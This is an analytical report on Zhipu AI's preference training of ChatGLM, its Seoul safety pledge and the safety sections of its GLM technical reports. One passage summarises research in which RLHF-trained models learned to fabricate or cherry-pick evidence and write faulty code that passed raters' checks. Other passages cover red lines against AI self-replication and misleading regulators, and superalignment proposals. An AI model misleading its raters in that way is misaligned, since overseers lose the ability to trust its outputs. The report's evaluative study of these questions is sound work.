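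These calculations treat each prompt as one observation, although two people judged it. Each area's percentages are all multiples of two, as we would expect if Zhipu combined the two judgements into one verdict on each of 50 prompts. Hou and colleagues don't explain how they settled disagreements, or whether annotators knew which model had written which answer.

### Style and substance

Hou and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because human preferences favour style and formatting over deep critical thinking. A reward model that learns from those preferences would then be good at improving stories and role-play but poor at mathematics. The programming result surprised them because, in their experience, the reward model had trouble finding errors in code. However, the programming prompts mostly asked for practical guidance, such as how to set up a software package on Linux, so an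 annotator could prefer a clearer explanation without checking a program.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) also suggests that presentation influences raters. In its experiments, overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency, and annotators preferred more assertive answers.

Zhipu's own AlignBench scores fit the explanation less well. The table shows how each category changed between SFT and PPO.

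| AlignBench category | Change at 6B | Change at 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | +0.29 | +1.05 |
| Logic | −0.12 | +0.60 |
| Role-play | −0.18 | +0.58 |
| Fundamental language | +0.07 | +0.53 |
| Writing | +0.41 | +0.47 |
| Advanced Chinese | −0.09 | +0.35 |
| Mathematics | +0.86 | −0.02 |
| Professional knowledge | +1.13 | −0.20 |

The 32B model improved slightly more in logic than in writing or role-play. The 6B model improved most in professional knowledge and mathematics, and got slightly worse at role-play. Some of these changes may be noise, since each category contains only 38 to 124 questions. But a gain of 0.86 in mathematics would be surprising if preferences rewarded only style.

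The many ties in mathematics suggest another explanation, that preference training may have failed to make the model better at mathematics. If both versions reach the same answer by similar steps, even a careful annotator has little reason to prefer either. If the training did fail in this way, the result wouldn't be much evidence about the raters.

*Does RLHF Scale?* helps to separate these explanations. Hou and colleagues trained the reward model on human preferences and on labels showing whether answers to mathematics and programming problems were correct. With a 32B reward model, PPO raised a 9B chatbot's score on a mathematics test from 48.2% to 53.5%. This shows that reinforcement learning can improve a chatbot's mathematics when the reward depends on the right answer. It is therefore more likely that the preference labels were part of the problem in the earlier work, though the chatbot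 and the training data had also changed.

The results for knowledge are more worrying. People preferred the 32B model's PPO answers on knowledge by 22 points, but GPT-4, which compared answers with verified reference answers, scored professional knowledge 0.20 points lower after PPO. This is what one would expect if better presentation had impressed annotators without making the content more accurate. It doesn't prove that people rewarded confident mistakes, because the drop is small and the two tests used different questions.

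### How well the reward model predicted people

Hou and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of answers to tasks from the human evaluation, using labels they had checked carefully. Each model scored the two answers separately and was right if it gave the higher score to the one people preferred. The 6B model was right 59% of the time and the 32B model 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on the training data was only slightly higher, at 64% and 68%, so memorising the training examples was not the main problem.

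An accuracy of 65% is less poor than it sounds, because many pairs contain answers of nearly equal quality and people often disagree about these comparisons too, as OpenAI found with its trained annotators. In *Llama 2*, Meta reported that its helpfulness model, which was 63.2% accurate overall, was right on 80.7% of pairs in which annotators judged one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those in which they judged the difference negligible or were unsure. Zhipu didn't publish such a breakdown, so its model could be fairly reliable on clear cases or mediocre on all of them.

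Hou and colleagues took the small improvement from 6B to 32B as a sign that larger reward models bring limited benefits, but two model sizes are weak evidence for that. They also don't give the size of the test set. If it had 400 pairs, the margin of error on each accuracy figure would be about five points, nearly as large as the improvement itself. In *Llama 2*, Meta tested several model sizes and increasing amounts of data, and concluded that accuracy had not yet levelled off.

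Later research suggests that the benefit of scale depends on what the reward model has to judge. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons built from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With more data, models of every size got better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws. On questions with a correct answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests. Subjective preferences showed no such trend, partly because the models became more neutral about style while some of the tests still favoured it.

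In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou and colleagues found much the same split. A chatbot trained with a 32B reward model did better than one trained with a 9B reward model on reasoning tasks, but worse on the parts of AlignBench that didn't test reasoning. They suspected that the larger reward model had learned the noise in people's preferences. So the limit they saw in 2024 may hold for questions of taste, but it probably doesn't apply to reward models in general.

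Stronger chatbots also gained less. With the reward model fixed at 32B, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9B chatbot to 1.9% for a 200B one. A larger model has less room to improve, which could explain some of the decline, but the result is discouraging for a developer that hopes to supervise a strong model with a weaker one.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a reward model is for training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranked every pair correctly worked less well than some less accurate ones because its scores were too close together. This helps to explain how a reward model with 65% accuracy could still improve ChatGLM, a result Hou and colleagues considered noteworthy. A developer therefore can't use the accuracy figure to predict how good the resulting chatbot will be.

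### Testing the reference reward

In one experiment, Hou and colleagues trained the 32B model with and without the reference reward, which subtracts a stored answer's score from each new answer's score. The reward rose by similar amounts in both cases.

ChatGLM-RLHF seems to describe drift from the SFT model the wrong way round. It reports that the KL divergence, which measures this drift, rose much less *without* the reference reward, so the model stayed closer to the SFT version, "as expected". Taken literally, this means that the reference reward increased the drift. The paper presents the result as support for the technique, so it probably swaps the two labels. It also doesn't compare the finished chatbots on AlignBench or with human raters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reference reward led to better answers.

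### Can people judge what they could not write?

If raters respond mainly to what they can see in an answer, RLHF may work poorly for tasks whose answers they can't check, such as a long program or an argument in an unfamiliar science. The reward model would learn from the raters' guesses and surface impressions, and the chatbot would then learn to match them.

Hou and colleagues offer a partial reply. They argue that as models improve, people find it harder to write ideal answers for supervised training, but collecting judgements is still feasible because judging an answer is easier than writing one. They cite Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, which compares naive Bayes and logistic regression, two statistical methods for sorting data into categories. Its experiments involve image models and no human judges, so the citation doesn't support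 the claim.

The claim is still plausible. Someone who can't write a good sonnet can often tell which of two sonnets is better. But judging a task can be easier than performing it and still be too hard to do reliably, especially in a hurry.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested that situation directly. Minlie Huang of Tsinghua, a co-author, had also worked on the ChatGLM-RLHF paper. Raters had three minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages, and ten minutes to judge computer programs. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure how often the raters were wrong.

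PPO training raised raters' approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one of the experiments on long passages, and by 18 points for programming. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters tended to run.

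Careful experts without these time limits would catch more of the errors. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters. But Zhipu's annotators also had to judge a very large number of comparisons, and the company doesn't say how long they spent on each or whether they looked up facts.

Zhipu's experiments can't show whether ChatGLM misled its raters in this way. To test this, Zhipu would have had to give raters questions with known answers, hide those answers from them, and count how often they approved mistakes before and after training. The weak result in mathematics could mean that raters couldn't tell good work from bad, or that they judged accurately and saw no improvement.

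### Whether the chatbot became safer

Hou and colleagues write that their pipeline lets ChatGLM produce "more helpful, safe, and aligned responses". But they don't report any experiment that measured harmlessness separately.

AlignBench is a poor substitute for a safety test. Liu and colleagues selected questions that were "safe and insensitive", so the benchmark rarely gives a model the chance to refuse a harmful request. They instruct GPT-4 to give a harmful answer only 1 or 2 points, the same score as an irrelevant answer or one with a serious factual error. A higher average could therefore come entirely from better writing or fewer mistakes. For open-ended questions, GPT-4 also scores whether an answer is responsible and considers possible risks. These scores are closer to a measure of safety, but the ChatGLM-RLHF paper doesn't include them.

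None of the eight areas in the human comparison was about safety either. Annotators chose the more suitable answer overall, and the reward model's 65% accuracy is for the same kind of combined judgement.

Meta's results in *Llama 2* show why it is useful to measure safety separately. On Meta's safety test set, its helpfulness model agreed with annotators 62.8% of the time and its dedicated safety model 64.5%. The gap was wider where annotators thought one answer was significantly better, with the helpfulness model wrong in about 10% of cases and the safety model in about 6%. Zhipu's combined figures might not reveal a difference of that size, or even that a chatbot had become more helpful but less safe.

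## What Zhipu promised in Seoul in May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a two-day AI summit in Seoul. It followed a summit at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. The press release, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names 16 organisations that had signed:

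- Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States;
- Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea;
- G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and
- Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu from China.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the pledge's drafters approached Chinese developers before the summit. They had wanted more Chinese companies to join, but only Zhipu did. At the time, Zhipu ranked third in market share among Chinese companies that supply language models to businesses.

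Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory until 7 February 2025, and people often still describe it that way. On that date officials added more organisations to the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The news service MLex (2025) identified them as the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. That brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, gives the same Chinese count.

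### Which models the pledge covers

The pledge applies only to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This wording comes from *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

Read strictly, the definition covers only a few models in the world at any time. By Zhipu's own rating, GLM-4 was close to that group when the company signed the commitments. Zhipu had fallen behind by 2026, so it could argue that the definition didn't cover its newer models.

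That argument would be fairly weak. Cohere and Naver weren't building the world's most capable models in 2024 either, so the strict reading would leave several signatories with almost nothing to do. It also conflicts with the purpose of the pledge. If the world's best model can help someone carry out a major cyberattack, a model that matches it six months later can too, even if a better one has appeared by then. But the signatories didn't say how close to the frontier a model must be, or who decides, so the point is still open to dispute.

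The commitments didn't define "severe risks" either, and they didn't list any, so each company has to choose which risks to cover as well as how to measure them.

### What the signatories undertook to do

The main commitments are in eight numbered paragraphs, and the early ones deal with managing risk. Each signatory promises to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the company's safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. For a developer that publishes open weights, foreseeable misuse includes removing the model's refusals, so testing only the version that still refuses would miss much of the risk.

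The most distinctive commitment is to set risk thresholds. Each signatory promised to state the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close its models are to that point. A company may base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model, but it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed the threshold.

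A hypothetical threshold would be a model breaking into a well-defended company network, without human help, in one attempt out of ten. A tester can measure that, unlike a promise to avoid "unacceptable cyber risk". Concordia AI notes that the Chinese industry commitments Zhipu joined in December 2024 put less emphasis on thresholds than the Seoul pledge does.

Companies set their own thresholds, so a developer could choose one that no model will reach for years. The signatories agreed to some checks on this. They should take advice from "trusted actors", including, where appropriate, their home governments (China's, in Zhipu's case), and their thresholds should fit the international agreements those governments have joined. They should also explain how they chose each threshold and give specific examples of intolerable risk. The public explanation is probably the most useful check, because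 it lets outside researchers object to a threshold that is too lenient.

Signatories also promise to explain which mitigations will keep risk below the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves and protecting unreleased weights from theft. These two measures do little once a company has published the weights. The commitments allow signatories to publish weights and set no separate rules for doing so. It is therefore especially important that Zhipu judge a model's risks correctly before release.

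If a model reaches a threshold, the company must follow a process it has set out in advance. It may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If mitigations can't achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the text, but a company that never sets thresholds can release any model without breaking it, although it will have broken the promise to set them.

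The remaining commitments support these. Signatories promised to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk, to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work, and to be open about how they carry out the pledge. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

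Signatories "will" assess risks and set thresholds, but the wording is weaker for other duties: they "should" consult trusted actors and explain their choices. A company that published thresholds without giving reasons would therefore have kept the central promise but not met the weaker expectation.

Signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices. These include red-teaming by both staff and outsiders, who deliberately try to make a model cause harm. They also include protecting model weights from theft, giving people incentives to report flaws, helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and reporting publicly on what models can and can't do. Some of these practices have little to do with severe risk, so a developer could keep part of its word by labelling generated images without telling anyone whether its models could help make a weapon.

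### The deadline and what a company may withhold

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, in France. That summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which gave Zhipu almost nine months. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the summit began. According to the UK government announcement, the frameworks would describe when severe risks become intolerable and what the companies would do to stay below their thresholds, so a general statement of ethical principles would not be enough.

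The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for missing the deadline and no one assigned to check compliance. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they announce the change and give their reasons. Zhipu's legal duties on content, by contrast, are enforceable. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the press release but wrote that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

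A company may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". For example, Zhipu could reasonably withhold the questions it uses to test a model's knowledge of pathogens, or a description of weak points in its own network.

The exception seems a much weaker justification for publishing no framework at all. The promise to publish one is in the opening paragraph and has no exception attached. The exception appears later, in the paragraph on being open about how the company carries out its commitments. Commercial secrecy is also a poor excuse because competitors have published their frameworks. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists frameworks from twelve signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but none from Zhipu.

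Under the commitments, companies that withhold details from the public should still share them with trusted actors, such as their home governments. Zhipu may have shared details with Chinese officials, and outsiders couldn't easily tell. A lack of publications is therefore weak evidence about how much safety work a company does internally, though it's much better evidence about whether the company kept the public part of its promise.

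### A checklist for readers

The table turns the undertakings into things that an outsider could look for. Roman numerals refer to the numbered paragraphs of the text.

| What a reader should be able to find | Basis | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| A public framework on severe risks by 10 February 2025 | Opening | General principles for responsible AI |
| Thresholds that a tester could check, with reasons and examples | II | A promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk |
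| For each new frontier model, the results of risk assessments and the distance from each threshold | I, II, VII | Scores for offensive or prohibited text |
| Mitigations for each severe risk, including what still works after the weights are public | III | A statement that the model has had safety training |
| A procedure for stopping development or release | IV | A delay with no stated test or threshold |
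| The people or team responsible | VI | A statement that safety is a priority |
| The part that outsiders play, even if they play none | VII, VIII | A partnership with no stated role in assessing risk |
| Public notice of any change in approach, with reasons | Opening | Dropping a commitment without comment |

Paragraph V, on continued investment, has no row because outsiders can rarely see what a company spends on testing. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is also hard to verify. Readers can check whether a company has a procedure for stopping development, but they will seldom hear about a model it abandoned.

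The framework is the only commitment with a fixed date, so it is the clearest to judge. A framework published in March 2025 would have been late but would still have given readers most of the information they wanted. A company could also state openly that it considered its models outside the definition of frontier AI, or that it no longer stood by the pledge, and readers could then judge its reasons. If it publishes nothing, they can't tell whether it has a private framework, disagrees with the pledge or has neglected it.

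Meeting an item on the list doesn't show that Zhipu acted because of the pledge. Before May 2024, its annotators were already scoring answers for safety, and it was already publishing its models' results on standard tests. Only something new, such as a first dangerous-capability test or a first threshold, would be evidence that the pledge had an effect. Even then, the company might have acted for other reasons, including the growing abilities of its own models.

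### What Zhipu's leaders have said

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, contributed a short statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the UK government press release. AGI usually means AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Zhang wrote that AGI could transform many aspects of life and that it brought a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". He said developers should therefore give priority to "robust safety measures to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards".

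Zhang's words could refer to content safety or to frontier risk. Zhipu was already training ChatGLM on human preferences, and a company could describe that work in the same way. Zhang didn't mention thresholds, severe risks or the framework that Zhipu had just promised to publish.

Some other signatories were more specific. Anna Makanju of OpenAI cited the company's existing Preparedness Framework, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, looked forward to discussing its framework in France. But Aidan Gomez of Cohere wrote about disinformation, data security and bias. Zhang's statement was therefore not unusually vague, and companies rarely use press release quotations to explain policy.

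Zhipu's leaders do not appear to have explained publicly, in English or Chinese, why the company signed. Possible reasons include concern about the risks, a wish for recognition abroad, and the small downside of a promise that nobody could enforce. More than one may apply, and there is little evidence for choosing between them.

Zhang was familiar with the idea of frontier risk. The website of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, lists Zhang among the signatories of a statement from Beijing in March 2024, ten weeks before Seoul. The text, in AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. A system should not seek undue power or substantially help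 anyone design weapons of mass destruction. It also should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of these red lines.

The Beijing statement is more demanding than the Seoul pledge in some ways. It sets the same limits for every developer, whereas the Seoul signatories choose their own. It puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross those limits, and it calls on them to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. However, most of its proposals are for governments, and Zhang's signature did not commit Zhipu to publish anything by a particular date. Given that signature, Zhipu probably understood what kinds of harm the Seoul pledge was about when it signed.

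Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua, has written more directly about controlling systems that are more capable than people. On 9 May 2024, twelve days before the Seoul announcement, Tang gave a talk called *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI* at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. According to ICLR's abstract, the talk would discuss the risks of AGI. One of Tang's slides listed "SuperIntelligence and SuperAlignment" under plans for GLM-4.5 and later models. Superalignment means keeping AI systems that surpass human experts in line with human values. The slides don't describe how Zhipu would work on this.

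That September in Venice, Tang signed another statement from the dialogues, which called for stronger safety guarantees from developers and for ways to verify their claims. In December, Tang made a fuller argument with lead author Minlie Huang, Wang and others in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024).

Huang and colleagues argue that the problem of raters who can't check an answer extends to models that know more than human experts, where the usual training on human feedback stops working because even experts can't judge the answers reliably.

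Huang and colleagues propose using three AI models, with human experts checking only a small share of cases. An attacker writes prompts meant to expose weaknesses in a learner, the model that the developer wants to improve. A critic assesses the learner's answers and explains their faults, and the learner trains on that feedback. The critic may also be wrong, and Huang and colleagues treat building a critic that works for all tasks as an unsolved problem.

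In one experiment, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2. The trained model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but well short of its full ability. This is mildly encouraging for people who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, though the experiment measured the model's skill at language tasks, not its safety.

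The paper is the clearest explanation by a Zhipu leader of why the company's existing training method might fail with more capable models. But Tang wrote it as a Tsinghua academic, and it is about how to train a model well. The Seoul framework was supposed to cover what Zhipu would do if training did not make a model safe enough.

Later public remarks have mostly concerned how far and how fast AI will advance. In September 2025 Zhang said the concept of artificial superintelligence was too vague to give a precise date for its arrival, and he expected AI to surpass people only in some respects by 2030, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025). In July 2026 Tang told staff in a memo that Zhipu would put AGI ahead of short-term commercial gains, and that "Anything short of the summit is failure," as quoted in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*.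 By then Zhipu was openly trying to build the kind of system that, as Tang and the other authors had warned, people might be unable to supervise.

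## What the GLM technical reports say about safety, 2022 to 2026

Zhipu's technical reports explain how it trained its main models and how well they did on tests. If the Seoul pledge changed how the company dealt with severe risks, the reports might well include its first dangerous-capability test or its first risk threshold.

The GLM-130B paper dates from 2022, before Zhipu had a public chatbot. The GLM-4 report came out in June 2024, weeks after the company signed the Seoul commitments. The reports on GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 followed in August 2025 and February 2026.

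| Question | GLM-130B (2022) | GLM-4 (June 2024) | GLM-4.5 (August 2025) | GLM-5 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a safety section? | Ethics statement, and an appendix on bias and toxicity | Yes, "Safety and Risks" | One paragraph and a table of scores | No |
| A content-safety benchmark? | Four, on bias, hate speech and toxic text | SafetyBench | SafetyBench | No |
| Red-teaming? | None in the main text | Yes, without results | No | No |
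| A dangerous-capability test? | None in the main text | No | No | Only a hacking benchmark, presented as a coding test |
| A risk threshold? | None in the main text | No | No | No |
| A mention of Seoul? | Written before the pledge | No | No | No |

Zhipu published less about safety with each report after GLM-4, and by GLM-5 it had stopped publishing even content-safety scores.

The GLM-4 report is hard to classify as coming before or after the pledge. Its main results are for GLM-4 (0520), which Zhipu named after its date, 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul announcement. Most of the safety work in the report must therefore predate the announcement, so it is better evidence of what Zhipu was already doing than of any change.

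### GLM-130B and the case for open release

GLM-130B was a large pre-trained model that, unlike a chatbot, had not been trained to refuse requests. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists telemarketing fraud, political propaganda and personal harassment as possible misuses, all of which do harm through the text the model produces.

They nevertheless argue that releasing the model would make such harms easier to prevent. Only governments and large companies could afford to train a model of this size, and nothing guarantees that they will use it well. Without access, outsiders may not recognise a model's role in a harm. With the weights, which give them much more to work with than an API does, researchers can study the model's internal states, look for the causes of bias or falsehood, and build tools that detect machine-written text.

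This argument is strong for a problem such as bias, which researchers can study for years while the model is in use. It is weaker for a model that can break into computer networks. Defenders also benefit from the model, but they need time to repair their systems, while an attacker can start on the day of release.

The developers did require applicants for the weights to agree in the licence not to use the model for anything harmful to society or people. That promise won't stop a determined criminal, but the application process gave the developers some idea of who had the model. The GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 reports direct readers to public download pages and mention no such condition. Zhipu continued to link openness with safety, however. In the conclusion of the GLM-4 report, Zeng and colleagues describe releasing weights and methods as a way to promote both accessibility and safety.

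The tests in the 2022 paper mostly compare GLM-130B with other large models on prejudice and offensive language. One test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,508 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. The more often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, the higher and worse its score. GLM-130B scored 65.8, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 67.2 and Meta's OPT-175B scored 69.5. With 1,508 pairs, GLM-130B's 1.4-point lead over GPT-3 could easily be due to chance.

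GLM-130B did better than the two other models on gender bias but worse than both on nationality bias. Zeng, Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on Chinese and English text may mix the biases of two cultures, so a test built around American categories would detect fewer of them. They acknowledge that the model might have specifically Chinese biases, for which no benchmark then existed.

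### GLM-4's "Safety and Risks" section

The GLM-4 report covers safety more fully than the other reports, though only in a short section. Zeng and colleagues write that they assess and reduce potential harms "to users in real-world scenarios". The Seoul pledge is mostly about harm to people who may never have used the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Zhipu's precautions began before pre-training, when it removed blacklisted web pages and text that contained sensitive keywords. Filters like this take little enough compute to run over trillions of words, but they are crude. If "bomb" were on its list, a keyword filter would discard a news report about a bombing but keep a chemistry text that explained the relevant reaction in technical language. Zhipu hasn't published the keywords or the blacklist, so outsiders can't tell whether they cover weapons, political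 topics, pornography or all of these.

In the next stage, alignment, Zhipu checked every training sample for safety and removed any that posed a potential risk. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether the filter looked at questions, answers or both. That matters because a filter that judged only questions would discard dangerous questions paired with good refusals, which are useful training material. Harmlessness was also one of the criteria for comparing answers, as it had been in the ChatGLM-RLHF work.

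Zhipu also had a red team that constantly asked the model tricky questions that tended to draw out unsafe answers. The company collected the harmful answers, had annotators improve them, and trained the model on the results. This is sensible because the annotators work on mistakes the model really makes.

However, the section contains no results from the red team, such as how often it succeeded or whether it succeeded less often after the extra training. It also omits the team's size and the subjects it covered. The team's aim was to find and correct bad answers, whereas a dangerous-capability test would measure what GLM-4 could help someone do if it didn't refuse. That question mattered at the time because Zhipu used the same post-training pipeline and data for GLM-4-9B and published that model's weights.

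### What SafetyBench measures

Zhipu used *SafetyBench* (2023), a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, for a public score. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Minlie Huang are among its authors, according to the reference list in *GLM-4.5*. Each question has one correct answer, so a program can mark the test quickly without a human judge.

The questions fall into seven categories. GLM-4 was tested only on a Chinese subset, and the table compares its percentage scores with those of three American models. The GPT-4 version is from June 2023.

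| Category | GLM-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Claude 3 Opus | GLM-4's difference from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and morality | 92.3 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 92.7 | −0.4 |
| Illegal activities | 91.3 | 93.3 | 91.3 | 91.7 | −2.0 |
| Mental health | 93.3 | 93.0 | 91.7 | 92.7 | +0.3 |
| Offensiveness | 86.3 | 87.7 | 85.3 | 86.3 | −1.4 |
| Physical health | 92.3 | 96.7 | 92.0 | 94.7 | −4.4 |
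| Privacy and property | 88.6 | 91.3 | 89.3 | 88.7 | −2.7 |
| Unfairness and bias | 66.0 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 66.0 | −7.3 |
| **Overall** | **87.2** | **89.7** | **87.9** | **87.5** | **−2.5** |

The subset leaves out "highly sensitive questions that tend to be censored" because, according to Zeng and colleagues, a company's API may block a question before it reaches the model, and different companies block different things. Leaving these questions out makes the comparison of the models themselves fairer. But the test then doesn't measure how GLM-4 handles the most sensitive subjects, which many readers would probably most want to know. The Chinese subset also doesn't show how GLM-4 behaves in English, although Zhipu had trained it mainly for Chinese and English.

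Zeng and colleagues conclude that GLM-4 is slightly behind the GPT-4 family, "especially on the Physical Health dimension". Their scores only partly support this, because GLM-4 trails GPT-4 by more on bias (7.3 points) than on physical health (4.4 points). The overall score is a plain average of the seven categories, so bias accounts for about two fifths of the total gap and physical health for a quarter. GLM-4 scores slightly higher than the two newer GPT-4 Turbo versions on physical health, but eight or nine points lower on bias.

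Error rates give some support to Zhipu's reading. GLM-4 got 7.7% of the physical health questions wrong, more than twice GPT-4's 3.3%. On bias, the error rates were 34% and 26.7%, a much smaller ratio. But this support comes only from the comparison with the oldest GPT-4 version, since the Turbo versions got 8% of the physical health questions wrong. It's also strange that the report doesn't discuss bias, by far GLM-4's lowest score. Claude 3 Opus got exactly the same score on bias, so the weakness wasn't peculiar to Zhipu.

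The number of questions limits what we can conclude from these differences. Nearly every category score ends in .0, .3 or .7, as it would if each category had 300 questions. If so, and if the models' errors were independent, the margin of error would be about seven points on the bias gap and under four on the physical health gap. Both gaps are probably real, but the 0.3-point overall difference between GLM-4 and Claude 3 Opus is very weak evidence of a real difference.

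A more basic limitation is that SafetyBench only tests whether a model can recognise a safe answer. An invented example would be a question that asks what to do after swallowing bleach, with calling a poison helpline as one of four options. Picking the helpline shows some knowledge of first aid, but not whether the model would explain how to poison someone else. *SafetyBench* reports a correlation between choosing safe answers and writing them, so the scores give some indication of a model's ordinary behaviour, but little of how it would respond to attempts at severe misuse.

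A high score can even come from knowledge that makes a model more capable in general. Zeng and colleagues say that the illegal activities category tests basic legal knowledge and that the physical health category requires common sense about the physical world. A more knowledgeable model should do better on both, whether or not it has learned to refuse anything. Two years later, CAISI ran a test closer to the Seoul commitments and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American reference models.

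### GLM-4.5 keeps the test and drops the red team

The GLM-4.5 report appeared six months after the deadline for publishing a safety framework. It has one paragraph on safety and one table, both about SafetyBench. Zhipu doesn't mention red-teaming or filtering out harmful training data, though it may have continued to do both.

GLM-4.5 scored 89.9 overall. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 each scored 90.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 89.7, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 83.5. On bias, GLM-4.5 scored 77.4, compared with 66.0 for GLM-4 a year earlier. The increase may reflect progress, but *GLM-4.5* doesn't specify which questions Zhipu used. It describes the full bilingual set of 11,435, but almost all the scores are again multiples of a third of a percentage point, which would be very unlikely with the full set. Zhipu probably used about 300 questions per category again, perhaps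 the same Chinese ones.

Zhipu names bias as the area that needs more work. Bias was GLM-4.5's lowest score, but all seven models in the table did worst there, and only Gemini scored higher than GLM-4.5. Relative to the other models, GLM-4.5 was weakest on offensiveness, where it scored 83.0 and Kimi K2 scored 90.3. Zhipu also writes that GLM-4.5 does well at "preventing responses related to Illegal Activities", but a multiple-choice test can't support that claim because the model never has to refuse a request.

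Zhipu still used people's judgements of safety in training. It collected about 5,000 prompts in 139 narrow categories and had annotators compare the model's answers, considering instruction following, safety and factual correctness. Zhipu trained a reward model on their preferences and combined its scores with those of AI judges, which used different marking guides depending on whether a question had a definite answer.

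Zhipu also found a good way to deal with rare failures, such as mixed languages, endless repetition and broken formatting. These problems often affected less than 1% of answers, so they rarely came up in ordinary training. Zhipu therefore collected prompts that were very likely to cause each problem and trained on those. The same approach would suit rare harmful answers, which can matter far more than bad formatting, but the report's examples all concern text quality.

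### How Zhipu trained GLM-5

For GLM-5, Zhipu started with supervised fine-tuning and then ran three stages of reinforcement learning, on reasoning, agent tasks and general quality. Agent tasks require the model to take a series of actions, such as searching the web or running commands.

The reasoning stage used problems in mathematics, science and programming, as well as problems that needed external tools. Zhipu chose questions that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never got right, but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve. GLM-5 wrote 32 answers to each question. A judge model or a checking program gave every answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the training program compared each reward with the rest of the group:

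advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 8 of the 32 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. As with ChatGLM, a group of answers with equal scores provides no training signal, so Zhipu looked for questions that were hard but solvable.

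In the ChatGLM-RLHF work, the reward came from a model of what annotators liked, and Zhipu added a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. GLM-5's reasoning stage does not require anyone to compare answers, and Zhipu removed the penalty there to improve the model faster. Removing it is less risky when a checker can verify the answer, because a wrong answer scores zero even if it is fluent.

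The agent stage worked in a similar way with longer tasks. Zhipu built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software problems on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each environment included tests that failed before the repair, to check whether the model had fixed the fault, and tests that already passed, to check whether it had broken something else. Zhipu also created thousands of tasks that involved typing commands into a computer, and search questions whose answers required evidence from several websites.

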